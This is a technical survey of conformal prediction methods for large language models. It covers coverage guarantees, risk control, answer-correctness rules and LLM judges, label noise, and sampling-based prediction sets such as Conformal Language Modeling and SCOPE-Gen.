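# Conformal uncertainty sets for large language models: sampling-based, API-only and selective-answering methods compared

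## Prediction sets with a coverage guarantee, and why free text is a hard case

Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers, and guarantees that the set contains a correct one at a rate the user chooses, such as 90% of the time. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed it from the late 1990s onwards. The guarantee does not depend on how good the model is, and it assumes very little about the data, which need not follow a bell curve or reach a minimum sample size. Less accurate models produce larger sets, and a large set for any given question is a sign that the model's best guess may be wrong.

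Researchers developed the theory for predicting a number or choosing from a known list of labels, such as naming the animal in a photograph. Large language models produce text by drawing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time from a probability distribution. The theory fits them less well because nobody can list all the texts a model might produce, and many providers return the text without its probabilities. Several families of methods try to get around these difficulties, all using the same short calibration argument. Some draw repeated answers from the model and calibrate how many to draw or keep, some work from the text alone, and some decline to answer a share of the questions.

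### The split conformal recipe

Split conformal prediction is the version in general use. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces it to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues. The method uses an already trained model and a calibration set of n questions with known answers, held out from training. The user picks a miscoverage level α, the highest rate at which they will allow prediction sets to contain no acceptable answer. The steps below closely follow *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021).

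1. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that is higher the less plausible answer y looks for question x. One minus the probability that the model gives to y is a common choice.
2. Compute the score of the correct answer to each calibration question. This gives n numbers, S₁ to Sₙ.
3. Sort them and take as the threshold q the score at rank k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
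4. For a new question, put into the set every possible answer whose score is at most q.

With 19 calibration questions and α = 0.1, (19+1) × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score, which is also the second largest. If the two largest scores are 0.78 and 0.93, the threshold is 0.78. Because the score is one minus the probability the model gives an answer, the set for a new question contains every answer with a probability of at least 0.22. If a question has four possible answers with probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, its set contains the first two.

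The rank uses n+1 rather than n because it counts the new question along with the n calibration questions. The difference matters most when calibration questions are few. With ten of them and a 90% target, the plain 90th percentile is the ninth score, which covers a new question only 9 times in 11, or 82%. The formula gives the tenth score, which raises coverage to 91%. When the rank exceeds n, no calibration score is high enough, so by convention the threshold is infinite and the set contains every possible answer. With 19 questions, this happens for any α under 0.05.

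### Why the coverage holds

The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that any reordering of the calibration and test questions has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from a single source satisfy this assumption. So does a random split of a fixed benchmark into calibration and test sets, even though those draws are not independent (a question placed in one set cannot appear in the other).

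Let Sₙ₊₁ be the score of the correct answer to the new question, which the user does not know. Since the same fixed function produces all n+1 scores, they inherit exchangeability from the questions. Suppose for the moment that no two are equal, and rank all n+1 together. The new score is equally likely to hold any of the n+1 ranks, so it has rank k or lower with probability k/(n+1). But it has rank k or lower exactly when at most k−1 calibration scores lie below it, which is to say exactly when it does not exceed the kth smallest calibration score. That score is q, and not exceeding q is the condition for the correct answer to enter the set. Therefore

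P(the set contains the correct answer) = k/(n+1) = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1) ≥ 1−α.

In the example this is 18/20, exactly 90%. Rounding up adds less than 1/(n+1), so coverage exceeds its target by less than that amount when the scores are distinct. Ties can only raise coverage, and Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates show that they add at most the probability that the new score ties with a calibration score. This probability is negligible for a finely graded score but larger for one built from counts, such as how many of 20 sampled answers agree, because it takes only a handful of values.

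Two common practices break the assumption. One is calibrating on trivia questions and then serving medical ones, which come from a different distribution, so the guarantee no longer holds. The other, which is easier to do without noticing, is using the calibration data to choose the score. In an exercise by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, a user with two fitted models picks the one that does better on the calibration set and then calibrates it on that same set. The coverage theorem doesn't apply in this case. It also doesn't apply if the user tunes a prompt, a sampling temperature or a similarity measure on the calibration questions.

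The proof holds however good or bad the score is. Even if the score were a random number, coverage would still be 90%. With four options per question, each option would then enter the set nine times in ten, and the average set would hold 3.6 of the four. A poor score therefore makes the sets larger but leaves the coverage guarantee intact. Efficiency is the usual term for how small and informative the sets are at a given coverage, and Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates call the choice of score the most important decision in applying the method. The proof also uses only the order of the scores, so squaring positive scores, or applying any other strictly increasing function, leaves every set unchanged.

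### What the guarantee averages over

Split conformal prediction gives a marginal guarantee, meaning that it holds on average over draws of both the calibration set and the test question. Coverage can differ substantially from that average for a particular calibration set or type of question.

Coverage is averaged over questions, so it can hide failures on particular groups of them. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which group A makes up 90% and group B 10%, with sets that always cover the truth in group A and never in group B. Overall coverage is 90%, but the sets are useless to anyone in group B. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved that no method can usefully guarantee 90% coverage on every individual question without further assumptions. If a method had coverage 1−α at essentially every question under every distribution, then for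 almost every question that has zero probability of recurring exactly, it would have to include each label, right or wrong, with probability at least 1−α. At 90% coverage, sets for such questions with four options would contain at least 3.6 options on average, which is no better than the random score. One can still aim for a guarantee within broad groups of questions, given enough calibration data in each.

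A user normally draws one calibration set and keeps the threshold it gives, so they need to know that threshold's coverage over all future questions. This coverage depends on which calibration questions happen to be drawn. If the questions are independent and the scores are continuous, its distribution is known exactly. Replacing each calibration score by its percentile in the true score distribution gives n independent uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. The threshold's coverage is the kth smallest of these numbers, which follows a Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution.

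For n = 250 and α = 0.1, the rank is 226 and coverage follows a Beta(226, 25) distribution, with mean 0.900 and standard deviation about 0.019. It is therefore common for a threshold to cover 88% or 92% of future questions, and nearly half of all calibration sets give coverage below the nominal 90%. With 1,000 questions, which Angelopoulos and Bates recommend for most purposes, the standard deviation falls to about 0.009. With the 19 questions of the worked example, it is 0.065, and about one calibration set in twelve gives coverage below 80%. The theorem still holds for 19 questions, but it gives a user little assurance about the coverage they will get from one particular calibration set.

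A high-probability guarantee deals with this directly. It adds a second number δ, the share of unlucky calibration sets that the user will tolerate, and requires that

P(error rate on future questions, given the calibration set, ≤ α) ≥ 1−δ.

Vovk showed that split conformal prediction already satisfies such a guarantee at a somewhat worse level. When run at level ε, it keeps its error rate under ε + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) for a fraction of at least 1−δ of calibration sets. Keeping the error rate under α therefore requires running the procedure at a stricter level. With n = 250 and α = δ = 0.1, the threshold moves from the 226th smallest score to the 243rd under this formula. If one uses the Beta distribution itself instead of the approximation, the 232nd is enough. Average coverage then rises to about 92.4%, and the prediction sets are larger than with the 226th.

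The high-probability guarantee also requires the questions to be independent draws from one distribution, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates explain that the argument for this guarantee relies on the quantiles of the calibration scores approaching the true quantiles, which exchangeability alone does not ensure. A claim of "90% coverage" can mean either guarantee, so a comparison between methods has to track which one each method offers.

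### Controlling other error rates

A missed answer is only one kind of loss. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the recipe to others, such as the fraction of correct items that a set leaves out. Let λ be a setting for which larger values give larger sets, and let L(λ) be the average loss over the calibration questions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Choose the smallest λ for which

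(n·L(λ) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on a new exchangeable question is then at most α, which is again a marginal guarantee. The added 1 is the maximum possible loss, assigned to the new question because its actual loss is unknown. With a miss as the loss and 19 questions, the condition is (misses + 1)/20 ≤ 0.1, which allows at most one miss. The smallest threshold that meets it is the 18th smallest score, the same threshold as in split conformal prediction, which is therefore a special case. The bound was nearly tight in an image-labelling test with 4,000 calibration images and α = 0.1, where the average share of missed objects over 1,000 random splits was 0.0996.

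The method requires a monotone loss, one that never increases as λ grows, and a most cautious setting that always meets the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without monotonicity the expected loss can be arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever α the user chose. They fix this by replacing each loss with its largest value over all more cautious settings, which preserves the guarantee but is overly conservative unless the loss was already nearly monotone. Work from 2026 has loosened the restriction. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) separates the proof into two steps, from monotonicity to the stability of the algorithm and from stability to risk control, so that other stable algorithms can use the second step alone. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) obtains guarantees on a finite grid of settings when the calibration set is large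 relative to the grid. Within the monotone case, *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) gives a construction that improves any valid procedure. The restriction matters in practice for language models. Coverage satisfies it, because adding answers to a set can never turn a hit into a miss. But the error rate among the questions a system chooses to answer can rise under a stricter rule for answering, because the rule may discard right answers faster than wrong ones.

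Learn Then Test, from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, does without monotonicity and gives a high-probability guarantee. The user fixes a grid of N settings and tests, for each, the hypothesis that its true risk exceeds α. With n independent questions and an observed average loss L(λ) below α, Hoeffding's inequality supplies the p-value

p(λ) = exp(−2n(α − L(λ))²).

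If the user keeps only the settings with p(λ) ≤ δ/N (the Bonferroni correction), then with probability at least 1−δ every setting kept has risk at most α, and the user may choose freely among them. But the correction can reject every setting. With 250 questions, α = δ = 0.1 and 100 settings, the cut-off is 0.001, while even a setting with no observed errors has a p-value of 0.0067. Fixed-sequence testing uses a less strict cut-off. It orders the settings in advance from most to least promising, tests each at the full level δ and stops at the first failure. In this example, settings with an observed loss up to about 0.032 can pass.

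When each answer is simply right or wrong, the binomial distribution gives a sharper result than Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose a rule that the user fixed in advance makes m errors on n independent questions. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound on its true error rate is

U = max{p : P(Bin(n, p) ≤ m) ≥ δ},

where Bin(n, p) is the number of errors in n independent trials that each fail with probability p. In words, U is the largest error rate at which so few errors would still have had a chance of at least δ. The true rate is at most U with probability at least 1−δ. Vovk sets this held-out bound beside the high-probability guarantee for conformal sets and finds the two nearly identical in form. At δ = 0.05, no errors in 100 questions give a bound of 3.0%, and five errors give about 10.2%. The gain over Hoeffding can be enormous: if the true error rate were 10%, a run of 250 questions without an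 error would have a probability of about 4 in a trillion, against the 0.0067 above. The bound applies to a single rule, however. Anyone who searches over many thresholds for one that passes still needs a correction like those of Learn Then Test.

### From multiple choice to free text

The classical recipe works for multiple-choice questions because the options are few and known, so step 4 can score each one. *API Is Enough* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes how Kumar and colleagues did this in 2023. They took the model's logits for the answer options, the raw numbers behind its token probabilities, and applied a softmax, which converts them to positive numbers that sum to one. The score then follows from each option's probability, as in the example with 19 questions.

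Using one minus the option's probability as the score tends to give the smallest sets on average, but Angelopoulos and Bates note that it covers hard groups of questions too rarely and easy ones too often. Their alternative, adaptive prediction sets, uses as its score the sum of the probabilities from the most likely option down to the correct one. The simple score can also produce empty sets. If calibration gives a threshold of 0.3, an option needs a probability of at least 0.7 to enter the set, so a question with options at 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 gets an empty set. An empty set always misses the correct answer, but the guarantee still holds if the average miss rate is at most α.

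Step 4 is infeasible for free text because there are too many possible answers to check. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens, and answers have no fixed length. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) point out in *Conformal Language Modeling* that replacing split conformal prediction with Learn Then Test does not by itself solve this, because finding every text that passes a threshold still requires checking every text. One can instead search approximately or draw samples from the language model. Many different texts may also answer the same question acceptably, so one needs an admission function, a rule that decides whether a generated answer counts as correct.

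The obvious fix is to sample, say, 20 answers and apply the threshold to those, but this limits coverage to the share of questions for which at least one sampled answer is correct. The rank argument still shows that a correct answer would score below the threshold often enough, but the prediction set can't include an answer that was never sampled. If none of the 20 answers is correct for 15% of questions, which is called failed sampling, no threshold can raise coverage above 85%. The classical method avoids this limit because it can always include every label. Conformal risk control similarly assumes that its most cautious setting meets the target, but here that setting is to keep all 20 answers, which may well not meet it.

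The other obstacle is that many of the obvious scores use token probabilities, and a user who reaches a model through a provider's interface may receive only text. In principle, the user can estimate an answer's probability by asking the same question many times and counting how often that answer appears. Su and colleagues calculate that an estimate within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes (1.96/(2 × 0.01))² = 9,604 samples per question. Conformal prediction uses only the order of the scores, so a much cruder estimate may be enough, and text-only methods depend on that.

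Token probabilities, where available, are often miscalibrated, meaning that answers with a stated probability of 90% are not right 90% of the time. Quach and colleagues cite several studies that found language models overconfident even when wrong, and others that found alignment training made this worse. More recently, *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) also reported miscalibration in open-weight models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, tested on eight datasets of extraction, classification and short question answering. Average confidence ranged from 74% to 97%, while actual error ranged from 3% on structured data extraction to 80% on open-domain questions.

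A conformal set keeps its coverage when the model is overconfident, for the same reason that it does with a random score. The sets would also stay the same size if the model overstated every probability according to one fixed increasing curve, because the order of the scores would not change. The harm comes from overconfidence that differs between questions. Suppose that on some calibration questions the model gives 0.95 to a wrong answer and 0.02 to the right one. If more than a tenth of the calibration questions are like this, the threshold at α = 0.1 has to rise to about 0.98. Every answer with a probability of at least 0.02 then enters the set on every other question, including those where the model gave the right answer a high probability.

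## What counts as a correct answer in the set

The admission function A(x, y) equals 1 if it accepts answer y for question x, and 0 otherwise. In multiple choice, it only has to check an option against the answer key. In free text, it usually compares a generated answer with a reference answer that the benchmark's annotators wrote, and accepts the generated answer if the two are close enough. The guarantee limits how often the set contains no answer that the function accepts, but an accepted answer may still be wrong. Quach and colleagues therefore state that their method assumes the admission function is a good proxy for quality.

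### Three targets

Let C(X) be the prediction set for question X and y* the reference answer. Work on language models uses three different targets:

- The set contains the reference answer: P(y* ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1−α.
- The set contains at least one acceptable answer: P(A(X, y) = 1 for some y in C(X)) ≥ 1−α.
- Every answer in the set is acceptable: P(A(X, y) = 1 for all y in C(X)) ≥ 1−α.

Suppose the question is "Who wrote *Frankenstein*?" and the reference is "Mary Shelley". Four possible sets then give these results:

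| Prediction set | Contains the reference | At least one acceptable | All acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary Shelley", "Percy Shelley" | yes | yes | no |
| "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley", "Percy Shelley" | no | yes | no |
| "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley" | no | yes | yes |
| empty set | no | no | yes |

Classical conformal prediction aims to include the reference answer in the set. This is too strict for free text, where the model would have to reproduce the annotator's exact wording, so most methods aim to include at least one acceptable answer. The notation can hide this change. *ConU* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2024) writes its guarantee as if the set contained the reference itself, but counts a set as correct when it contains a sampled answer that its rule treats as equivalent to the reference.

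*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) expresses the goal of including at least one acceptable answer through a single score for each question, the lowest nonconformity score among the acceptable sampled answers. The set contains an acceptable answer exactly when this score is at or below the threshold, so the score can replace the reference answer's score in split conformal calibration. If no sampled answer is acceptable, the score is infinite.

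Requiring every answer to be acceptable favors smaller sets. Adding an answer can lower the chance that the set is free of errors but never raise it, and an empty set always meets this target. Coverage, by contrast, never falls when an answer is added. The two targets are the same for a set with exactly one answer. Quach and colleagues use both: their sets of whole answers contain at least one acceptable answer, and from these they select individual sentences, such as single findings in a radiology report, that must all be correct. Each guarantee holds for at least a share 1−δ of calibration sets, so both hold together for at least 1−2δ.

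### The rules in use and where they fail

Exact match is the strictest common rule. Quach and colleagues apply it to TriviaQA, a benchmark of trivia questions with short answers, after lowercasing the text and removing articles and punctuation. It rejects "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley" unless the annotators listed that form, and it rejects correct answers they didn't think of. If the question asks for a moon of Jupiter and the reference answers are Io, Europa, Ganymede and Callisto, the correct answer "Amalthea" is marked wrong. Looser comparisons with the same four references don't reliably fix this, because Amalthea isn't a rewording of any of them.

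ROUGE-L measures word overlap by finding the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. In its balanced form, the score is twice the length of that sequence divided by the total number of words in the two texts. Quach and colleagues require at least 0.35 for news summaries and 0.4 for single sentences, thresholds they picked by manual checks. *SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) uses 0.3 for question answering. Suppose the reference is "The vaccine prevents infection". The answer "The vaccine never prevents infection" contains all four words of the reference and scores 8/9, or 0.89. "It stops people catching the virus" shares only "the" and scores 0.2. At any of these thresholds, the contradiction counts as correct and the paraphrase does not. Wang, Fan and Wang note that overlap works better when the model answers from a supplied passage, because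 the passage contains the reference's wording.

Sentence similarity uses a trained model to score how close two texts are in meaning. The threshold is 0.7 in *ConU* and 0.6 by default in *SAFER*. An answer that scores 0.65 is therefore wrong in *ConU* but correct under *SAFER*'s default, so "90% coverage" means something different in each paper. These models can recognise a paraphrase that shares no words with the reference, but a negated paraphrase, such as "The vaccine does not stop people catching the virus", may also score above the threshold because it is on the same topic.

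Two-way entailment is better suited to negation. A classifier decides whether one text implies, contradicts or is neutral towards another, and the rule accepts an answer only if the answer and the reference imply each other. *SAFER* includes this rule with a threshold of 0.5. The rule can reject a correct answer because it contains extra detail. For example, "Io, which has active volcanoes" implies "Io", but "Io" doesn't imply anything about volcanoes. Requiring only that the answer imply the reference would admit such answers, along with some that add a false detail to the right name.

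The most flexible automatic rule is to have another language model judge the answer. In *SAFER*, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters receives the reference and the answer, but not the question, and must reply "Correct" or "Wrong". If the question is which country has Tbilisi as its capital and the reference is "Georgia", the judge cannot tell that "Georgia, in the American South" is wrong. Stronger judges can come close to human marking when they have a reference. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared GPT-4o's verdicts on mathematics and science answers with those of two human annotators and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

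Some rules are specific to a field. For chest X-ray reports, Quach and colleagues run a labelling model on the generated report and on the radiologist's, and accept the generated report if all 14 labels match. The labels record whether a finding is present but not which side of the chest it is on, so a report that places fluid around the wrong lung could pass. Quach and colleagues think the most reliable rule is to rely on the judgment of real users, or on a majority vote of annotators with clear instructions, though this is often costly.

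The choice of rule changes the measured error rate. With the OpenChat-3.5 model on TriviaQA and identical risk settings, Wang, Fan and Wang found no accepted answer in 4.8% of final sets under the model judge, 5.7% under ROUGE-L and 9.4% under two-way entailment. All three rates were far below the permitted 52.5%, which confirms that the calibration works with any of the rules. But each run used the same rule to calibrate its sets and to mark them, so the sets may differ as well as the marking, and the results can't show which rule is right.

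### What judge error does to the guarantee

Suppose a user calibrates at α = 0.1 with a judge, so that the judge finds an acceptable answer in 90% of future sets. Let c be the true coverage, a the share of sets without a correct answer that the judge wrongly accepts, and b the share of sets with a correct answer that it wrongly rejects. The judge accepts a set either rightly or wrongly, so

0.90 = c(1 − b) + (1 − c)a, which gives c = (0.90 − a)/(1 − a − b).

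With a = 5% and no wrong rejections, true coverage is 0.85/0.95 = 89.5%. The loss is only half a point because few sets lack a correct answer. Wrong rejections raise true coverage. If the judge also rejects 2% of the sets that contain a correct answer (b = 2%), true coverage is 0.85/0.93 = 91.4%, and at b = 5% it is 94.4%. The two kinds of error cancel at b = 0.56%. If the judge never accepts wrongly, true coverage is at least 90% however often the judge rejects correct answers, which agrees with a result that Quach and colleagues prove for any rule stricter than the true one. A stricter judge leads to larger sets, and it also makes failed sampling look more common, so that some targets become unattainable.

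The 5% here refers to whole sets, and a judge that wrongly accepts 5% of individual wrong answers can cause a much larger error in coverage. If a set contains ten wrong answers and the judge errs on each independently, it accepts at least one with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%. If every set without a correct answer were like this, and the judge never rejected a correct answer, true coverage would be (0.90 − 0.40)/0.60, or about 83%. Assuming independence is pessimistic when the ten answers are rewordings of one another, since the judge will probably treat them alike. Even so, a judge's accuracy on single answers can't be used as its accuracy on sets.

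One remedy is to measure the judge's errors and correct for them. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, do this for a test of whether a language model's failure rate is below a limit α. The test would also suit a prediction-set method with a fixed threshold, if a set without a correct answer counts as a failure. In the notation above, a true failure rate of α appears to the judge as

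α′ = b + (1 − a − b)α.

With a = 5%, b = 2% and α = 10%, this is 11.3%, so a judge reporting 11% failures would be consistent with a true rate just under 10%. The user has to estimate a and b from a small sample with human labels, however, and the estimates are uncertain. Feng and colleagues lower the cut-off to allow for this:

α′ − z√(α′(1−α′)/N + α²a(1−a)/n₁ + (1−α)²b(1−b)/n₀),

where N is the number of cases that only the judge has labelled, n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of failures and successes in the human-labelled sample, and z is 1.645 for a 5% risk of passing a system that should fail. With N = 10,000, n₁ = 20 and n₀ = 200, the cut-off drops from 11.3% to about 9.6%. Over 90% of the variance under the square root comes from the 220 human labels, so adding more judge labels would hardly help. Feng and colleagues also show that the method beats a test on the human labels alone only if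 the judge is good enough.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) instead reduces the judge's errors by letting it withhold a verdict when it is uncertain. The paper sets the cut-off so that, with high probability, the error rate among the remaining verdicts stays under a limit. Retrieving documents for the judge then recovers many of the verdicts it would otherwise withhold. A user could count each withheld verdict as a rejection, which would make the sets somewhat larger but leave fewer wrong acceptances.

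### Why results on random label noise are too reassuring

In earlier work on classification, *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) argue that ordinary conformal prediction still covers the true label unless the label noise is adversarial. The intuition is that a random wrong label usually looks less plausible than the right one, so it has a higher nonconformity score and pushes the threshold up. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) makes no assumptions about how the labels went wrong, and finds that coverage can then be above or below its target.

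*IntroConformal* (2026) gives a recent example of harmless noise. Its method removes doubtful claims from a vision-language model's descriptions of images. The paper flipped a random 5%, 10% or 15% of the calibration labels and measured the error against the true ones. The error rate fell from 5.4% with clean labels to below 0.1% at 15% noise, against a limit of 10%, but the method abstained in 77% of cases, up from 25%. Most of the claims that survive are true, so random flips raise the share that appear false. If 5% of them are false and 10% of the labels flip, 14% appear false, and calibration sets a stricter threshold.

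Judge errors are unlikely to be random in this way. Suppose a model repeats a popular misconception in 15 of 20 samples and the judge marks it correct. The calibration set then records a very low nonconformity score for a wrong answer labelled correct. If this happens often enough, the threshold falls, and sets for other questions lose correct answers that the model gave less often. Corrections designed for random noise don't apply to such errors. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) can recover the threshold that clean labels would have given, but it requires a known noise level and errors that, given the true label, don't depend on the input. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025), which updates its threshold as data arrive, removes the coverage gap for uniform noise at a known rate.

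A test that uses the same judge for calibration and evaluation can't detect the judge's mistakes. *LEC* (2025) reports that its error rate on TriviaQA stayed within its limit with a language model as judge, and describes this as robustness to noisy labels. But the same judge also marked the test answers, so the result only shows that the error rate measured by the judge stayed within the limit. Checking the true error rate would require human labels on at least a sample of the test questions.

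### Paraphrases and the size of the set

Ten samples from a language model may all give the same answer in different words, so semantic clustering groups them by meaning. One simple procedure takes the answers in turn, compares each with one member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none is equivalent. The equivalence test can be any of the rules above, such as two-way entailment. *ConU* uses the group sizes in its uncertainty score. A user can also keep one answer per group in the final set.

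In *SConU*, a paper mainly about declining unusual questions, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They drew ten answers per question on TriviaQA and on CoQA, a benchmark of conversational questions about a passage, and averaged the set sizes over 100 random splits.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5 model | Mean size before merging | Mean size after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 3B | 8.07 | 1.08 |
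| TriviaQA | 7B | 8.77 | 1.05 |
| TriviaQA | 14B | 9.18 | 1.03 |
| CoQA | 3B | 8.65 | 1.12 |
| CoQA | 7B | 8.80 | 1.04 |
| CoQA | 14B | 8.84 | 1.03 |

Larger models have larger sets before merging, which would normally mean that they are less certain, but they have smaller sets after merging. This is probably because larger models give the same answer more consistently, so more of their ten samples pass the threshold together. Set size before merging therefore partly measures repetition, and can rank models in the wrong order.

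Merging preserves coverage only if it never groups a correct answer with a wrong one. A similarity rule that groups a correct statement with its negation might keep only the negation. Merging before calibration is safest because the calibration then counts any such losses. Quach and colleagues similarly reject near-duplicates while building the set. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) goes further and builds its sets from groups of meanings throughout. A stricter matching rule lowers the matchability ceiling, the paper's term for the limit that failed sampling puts on coverage.

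Set sizes reported without merging are therefore hard to interpret. A size of eight could mean eight competing answers or one answer in eight wordings, and only the first should worry a user. This also makes it hard to compare papers. Wang and colleagues report average sizes of 1.03 to 2.34 on TriviaQA for *ConU*, also with ten candidates per question. Their models differ from those in the table, but even with the same models, these figures would be comparable with 8.07 or 1.08 only if both papers counted answers in the same way. When the merged size is near one, the set rarely offers a choice, so its coverage is close to the accuracy of a single answer.

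## How many answers to sample: Conformal Language Modeling, TRON and SAFER

Sampling more answers makes it more likely that at least one is correct, but each requires another model call and may add a wrong answer to the set. One can calibrate the number of samples like any other threshold. In Conformal Language Modeling, Quach and colleagues check the answers as they arrive and stop once the set looks good enough, so the number differs between questions. Two later methods, TRON and SAFER, set one number of samples for all questions and then filter the answers.

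### The loop in Conformal Language Modeling

The method uses three scores, each with its own threshold: the similarity between two answers (λ₁), the quality of a single answer (λ₂) and the confidence of the whole set (λ₃). For each question it runs this loop:

1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Discard the answer if its quality is below λ₂, or if its similarity to an answer already in the set is above λ₁. Otherwise add it to the set.
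3. Stop if the confidence of the set is at least λ₃, or if the number of samples has reached a cap. Otherwise return to step 1.

Quach and colleagues measure similarity with ROUGE-L. Their quality score is the probability that the model gives to the answer, adjusted so that long answers do not score too low merely for being long. For the confidence of the set they compare four options:

- First-K counts the answers in the set and discards nothing, so every question gets the same number of samples.
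- First-K+Reject counts the samples drawn so far, but discards near-duplicates.
- Max takes the highest quality score in the set.
- Sum adds up the quality scores in the set.

Suppose the question is again who wrote *Frankenstein*, with λ₁ = 0.8, λ₂ = 0.05 and λ₃ = 0.6. The model first produces "Percy Shelley", which has a quality of 0.15 and enters the set. The second sample is also "Percy Shelley", so the loop discards it as a duplicate. The third is "Mary Shelley", with a quality of 0.50. It shares one of its two words with the answer in the set, so the similarity is 0.5 and it enters. Under Sum, the confidence is now 0.65 and the loop stops with two answers after three samples. Under Max, the confidence is 0.50, so sampling continues.

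Max and Sum need token probabilities, while First-K needs only text. Quach and colleagues group First-K+Reject with the methods that have access to the model's logits, but they describe it as only comparing texts and counting samples. Someone who receives only text could therefore run it if they leave out the quality threshold. They could also replace the model's probability with a text-based quality score, because the guarantee holds for any scores that the user fixes before calibration.

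### Calibrating three thresholds at once

Split conformal prediction calibrates a single threshold, so it cannot set three together. Conformal risk control does not apply either, because it requires a monotone loss, and here loosening a threshold can make the set miss a correct answer it would otherwise have included. Under Sum, for example, a lower quality threshold may admit a weak answer whose score pushes the total past λ₃, which stops sampling before the correct answer arrives.

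Quach and colleagues use Learn Then Test instead. They take a grid of configurations λ = (λ₁, λ₂, λ₃), run the loop on n calibration questions under each one, and count the questions whose set contains no acceptable answer. If there are m such misses, the p-value is

p(λ) = P(Bin(n, α) ≤ m),

the chance of seeing so few misses if the true miss rate were exactly α. With 250 questions and α = δ = 0.1, a single configuration passes with 18 misses (p is about 0.08) and fails with 19 (about 0.12). Hoeffding's inequality would allow only 8.

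The grid makes this harder because twenty values for each threshold give 8,000 configurations, and with the Bonferroni correction a configuration could pass with at most 7 misses in 250. Quach and colleagues avoid most of this loss with Pareto testing. They use one part of the calibration data to find the configurations with the best trade-offs between misses and cost, and order them from most to least likely to pass. They then apply fixed-sequence testing in that order to the rest of the data.

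The user can then pick the cheapest configuration that passes, even by looking at the calibration data again. Quach and colleagues give equal weight to the average set size and the share of excess samples, meaning those drawn after the first acceptable answer has already appeared. If no configuration passes, the method returns no sets at all. Otherwise the guarantee is

P( P(C(X) contains an acceptable answer | calibration set) ≥ 1−α ) ≥ 1−δ.

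The inner probability is over new questions and their sampled answers, and the outer one is over calibration sets. Quach and colleagues point out that the questions must be independent, so the guarantee doesn't cover conversations in which each prompt depends on the previous one.

### Results with a cap of 20 samples

Quach and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, with δ = 0.05 and at most 20 samples per input. LLaMA-13B answered TriviaQA questions, a fine-tuned T5-XL model summarised CNN and Daily Mail articles, and an image encoder joined to a small GPT-2 model wrote reports on chest X-rays. They averaged the results over 100 random splits. On TriviaQA, each split had about 1,470 questions for ordering the configurations, 2,930 for testing them and 10,270 for measuring the results.

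The average miss rate stayed at or below its target on all three tasks. Max, Sum and First-K+Reject came close to the target. First-K was more conservative, probably because its only setting is a whole number of samples.

Token probabilities helped most on TriviaQA. Averaged over the attainable values of α, Max and Sum gave sets less than half the size of First-K's. For summaries and X-ray reports, First-K's sets were about as small as the others. Max usually drew fewer excess samples than Sum or First-K. First-K+Reject gave sets about as small as the other methods with rejection did, but it saved little sampling because the model has already been called by the time a duplicate is discarded.

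The tasks probably differ because the probability of a long text is weak evidence of whether the text is acceptable. In the worked summarisation examples, calibration switched the quality threshold off, so the loop discarded only redundant summaries. In one example, the loop stopped at the ninth summary because the combined scores passed the threshold of 1.02, although that summary did not have the highest score. The worked X-ray examples use α = 0.7, which allows the sets to miss in 70% of cases.

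The cap limits which values of α are useful. No configuration can meet an α below the miss rate with all 20 samples, and one sample is enough if α is above the miss rate of a single answer. Quach and colleagues recommend choosing the cap on separate development data, based on how many samples one can draw in the worst case. Their models are small by current standards, and a stronger model would miss less often at the same cap.

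### Fewer correctness checks: SCOPE-Gen

Calibrating the loop can take 20 correctness checks per calibration question, because some configurations discard the first correct answer and the user then needs to know whether later answers are also correct. The checks are expensive if a radiologist has to do them.

Kladny, Schölkopf and Muehlebach (2024), in *Conformal Generative Modeling with Improved Sample Efficiency through Sequential Greedy Filtering*, split the loop into three stages. Their method, SCOPE-Gen, first samples answers until a score passes a threshold. A diversity filter then keeps answers that differ from one another, and a quality filter keeps the best of those. The final set contains a correct answer only if the first stage finds one and neither filter removes every correct answer, so the probabilities multiply:

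1−α = (1−α₀)(1−α₁)(1−α₂).

For α = 0.3 with equal levels, each stage may fail about 11.2% of the time. Each stage has only one threshold, so ordinary split conformal prediction can calibrate it, and the checker can stop at the first correct answer for each question. Questions with failed sampling get an infinite score in the first stage. If there are too many of them, the threshold becomes infinite and the method rejects the calibration. Each stage needs its own calibration questions, because otherwise the thresholds would depend on one another.

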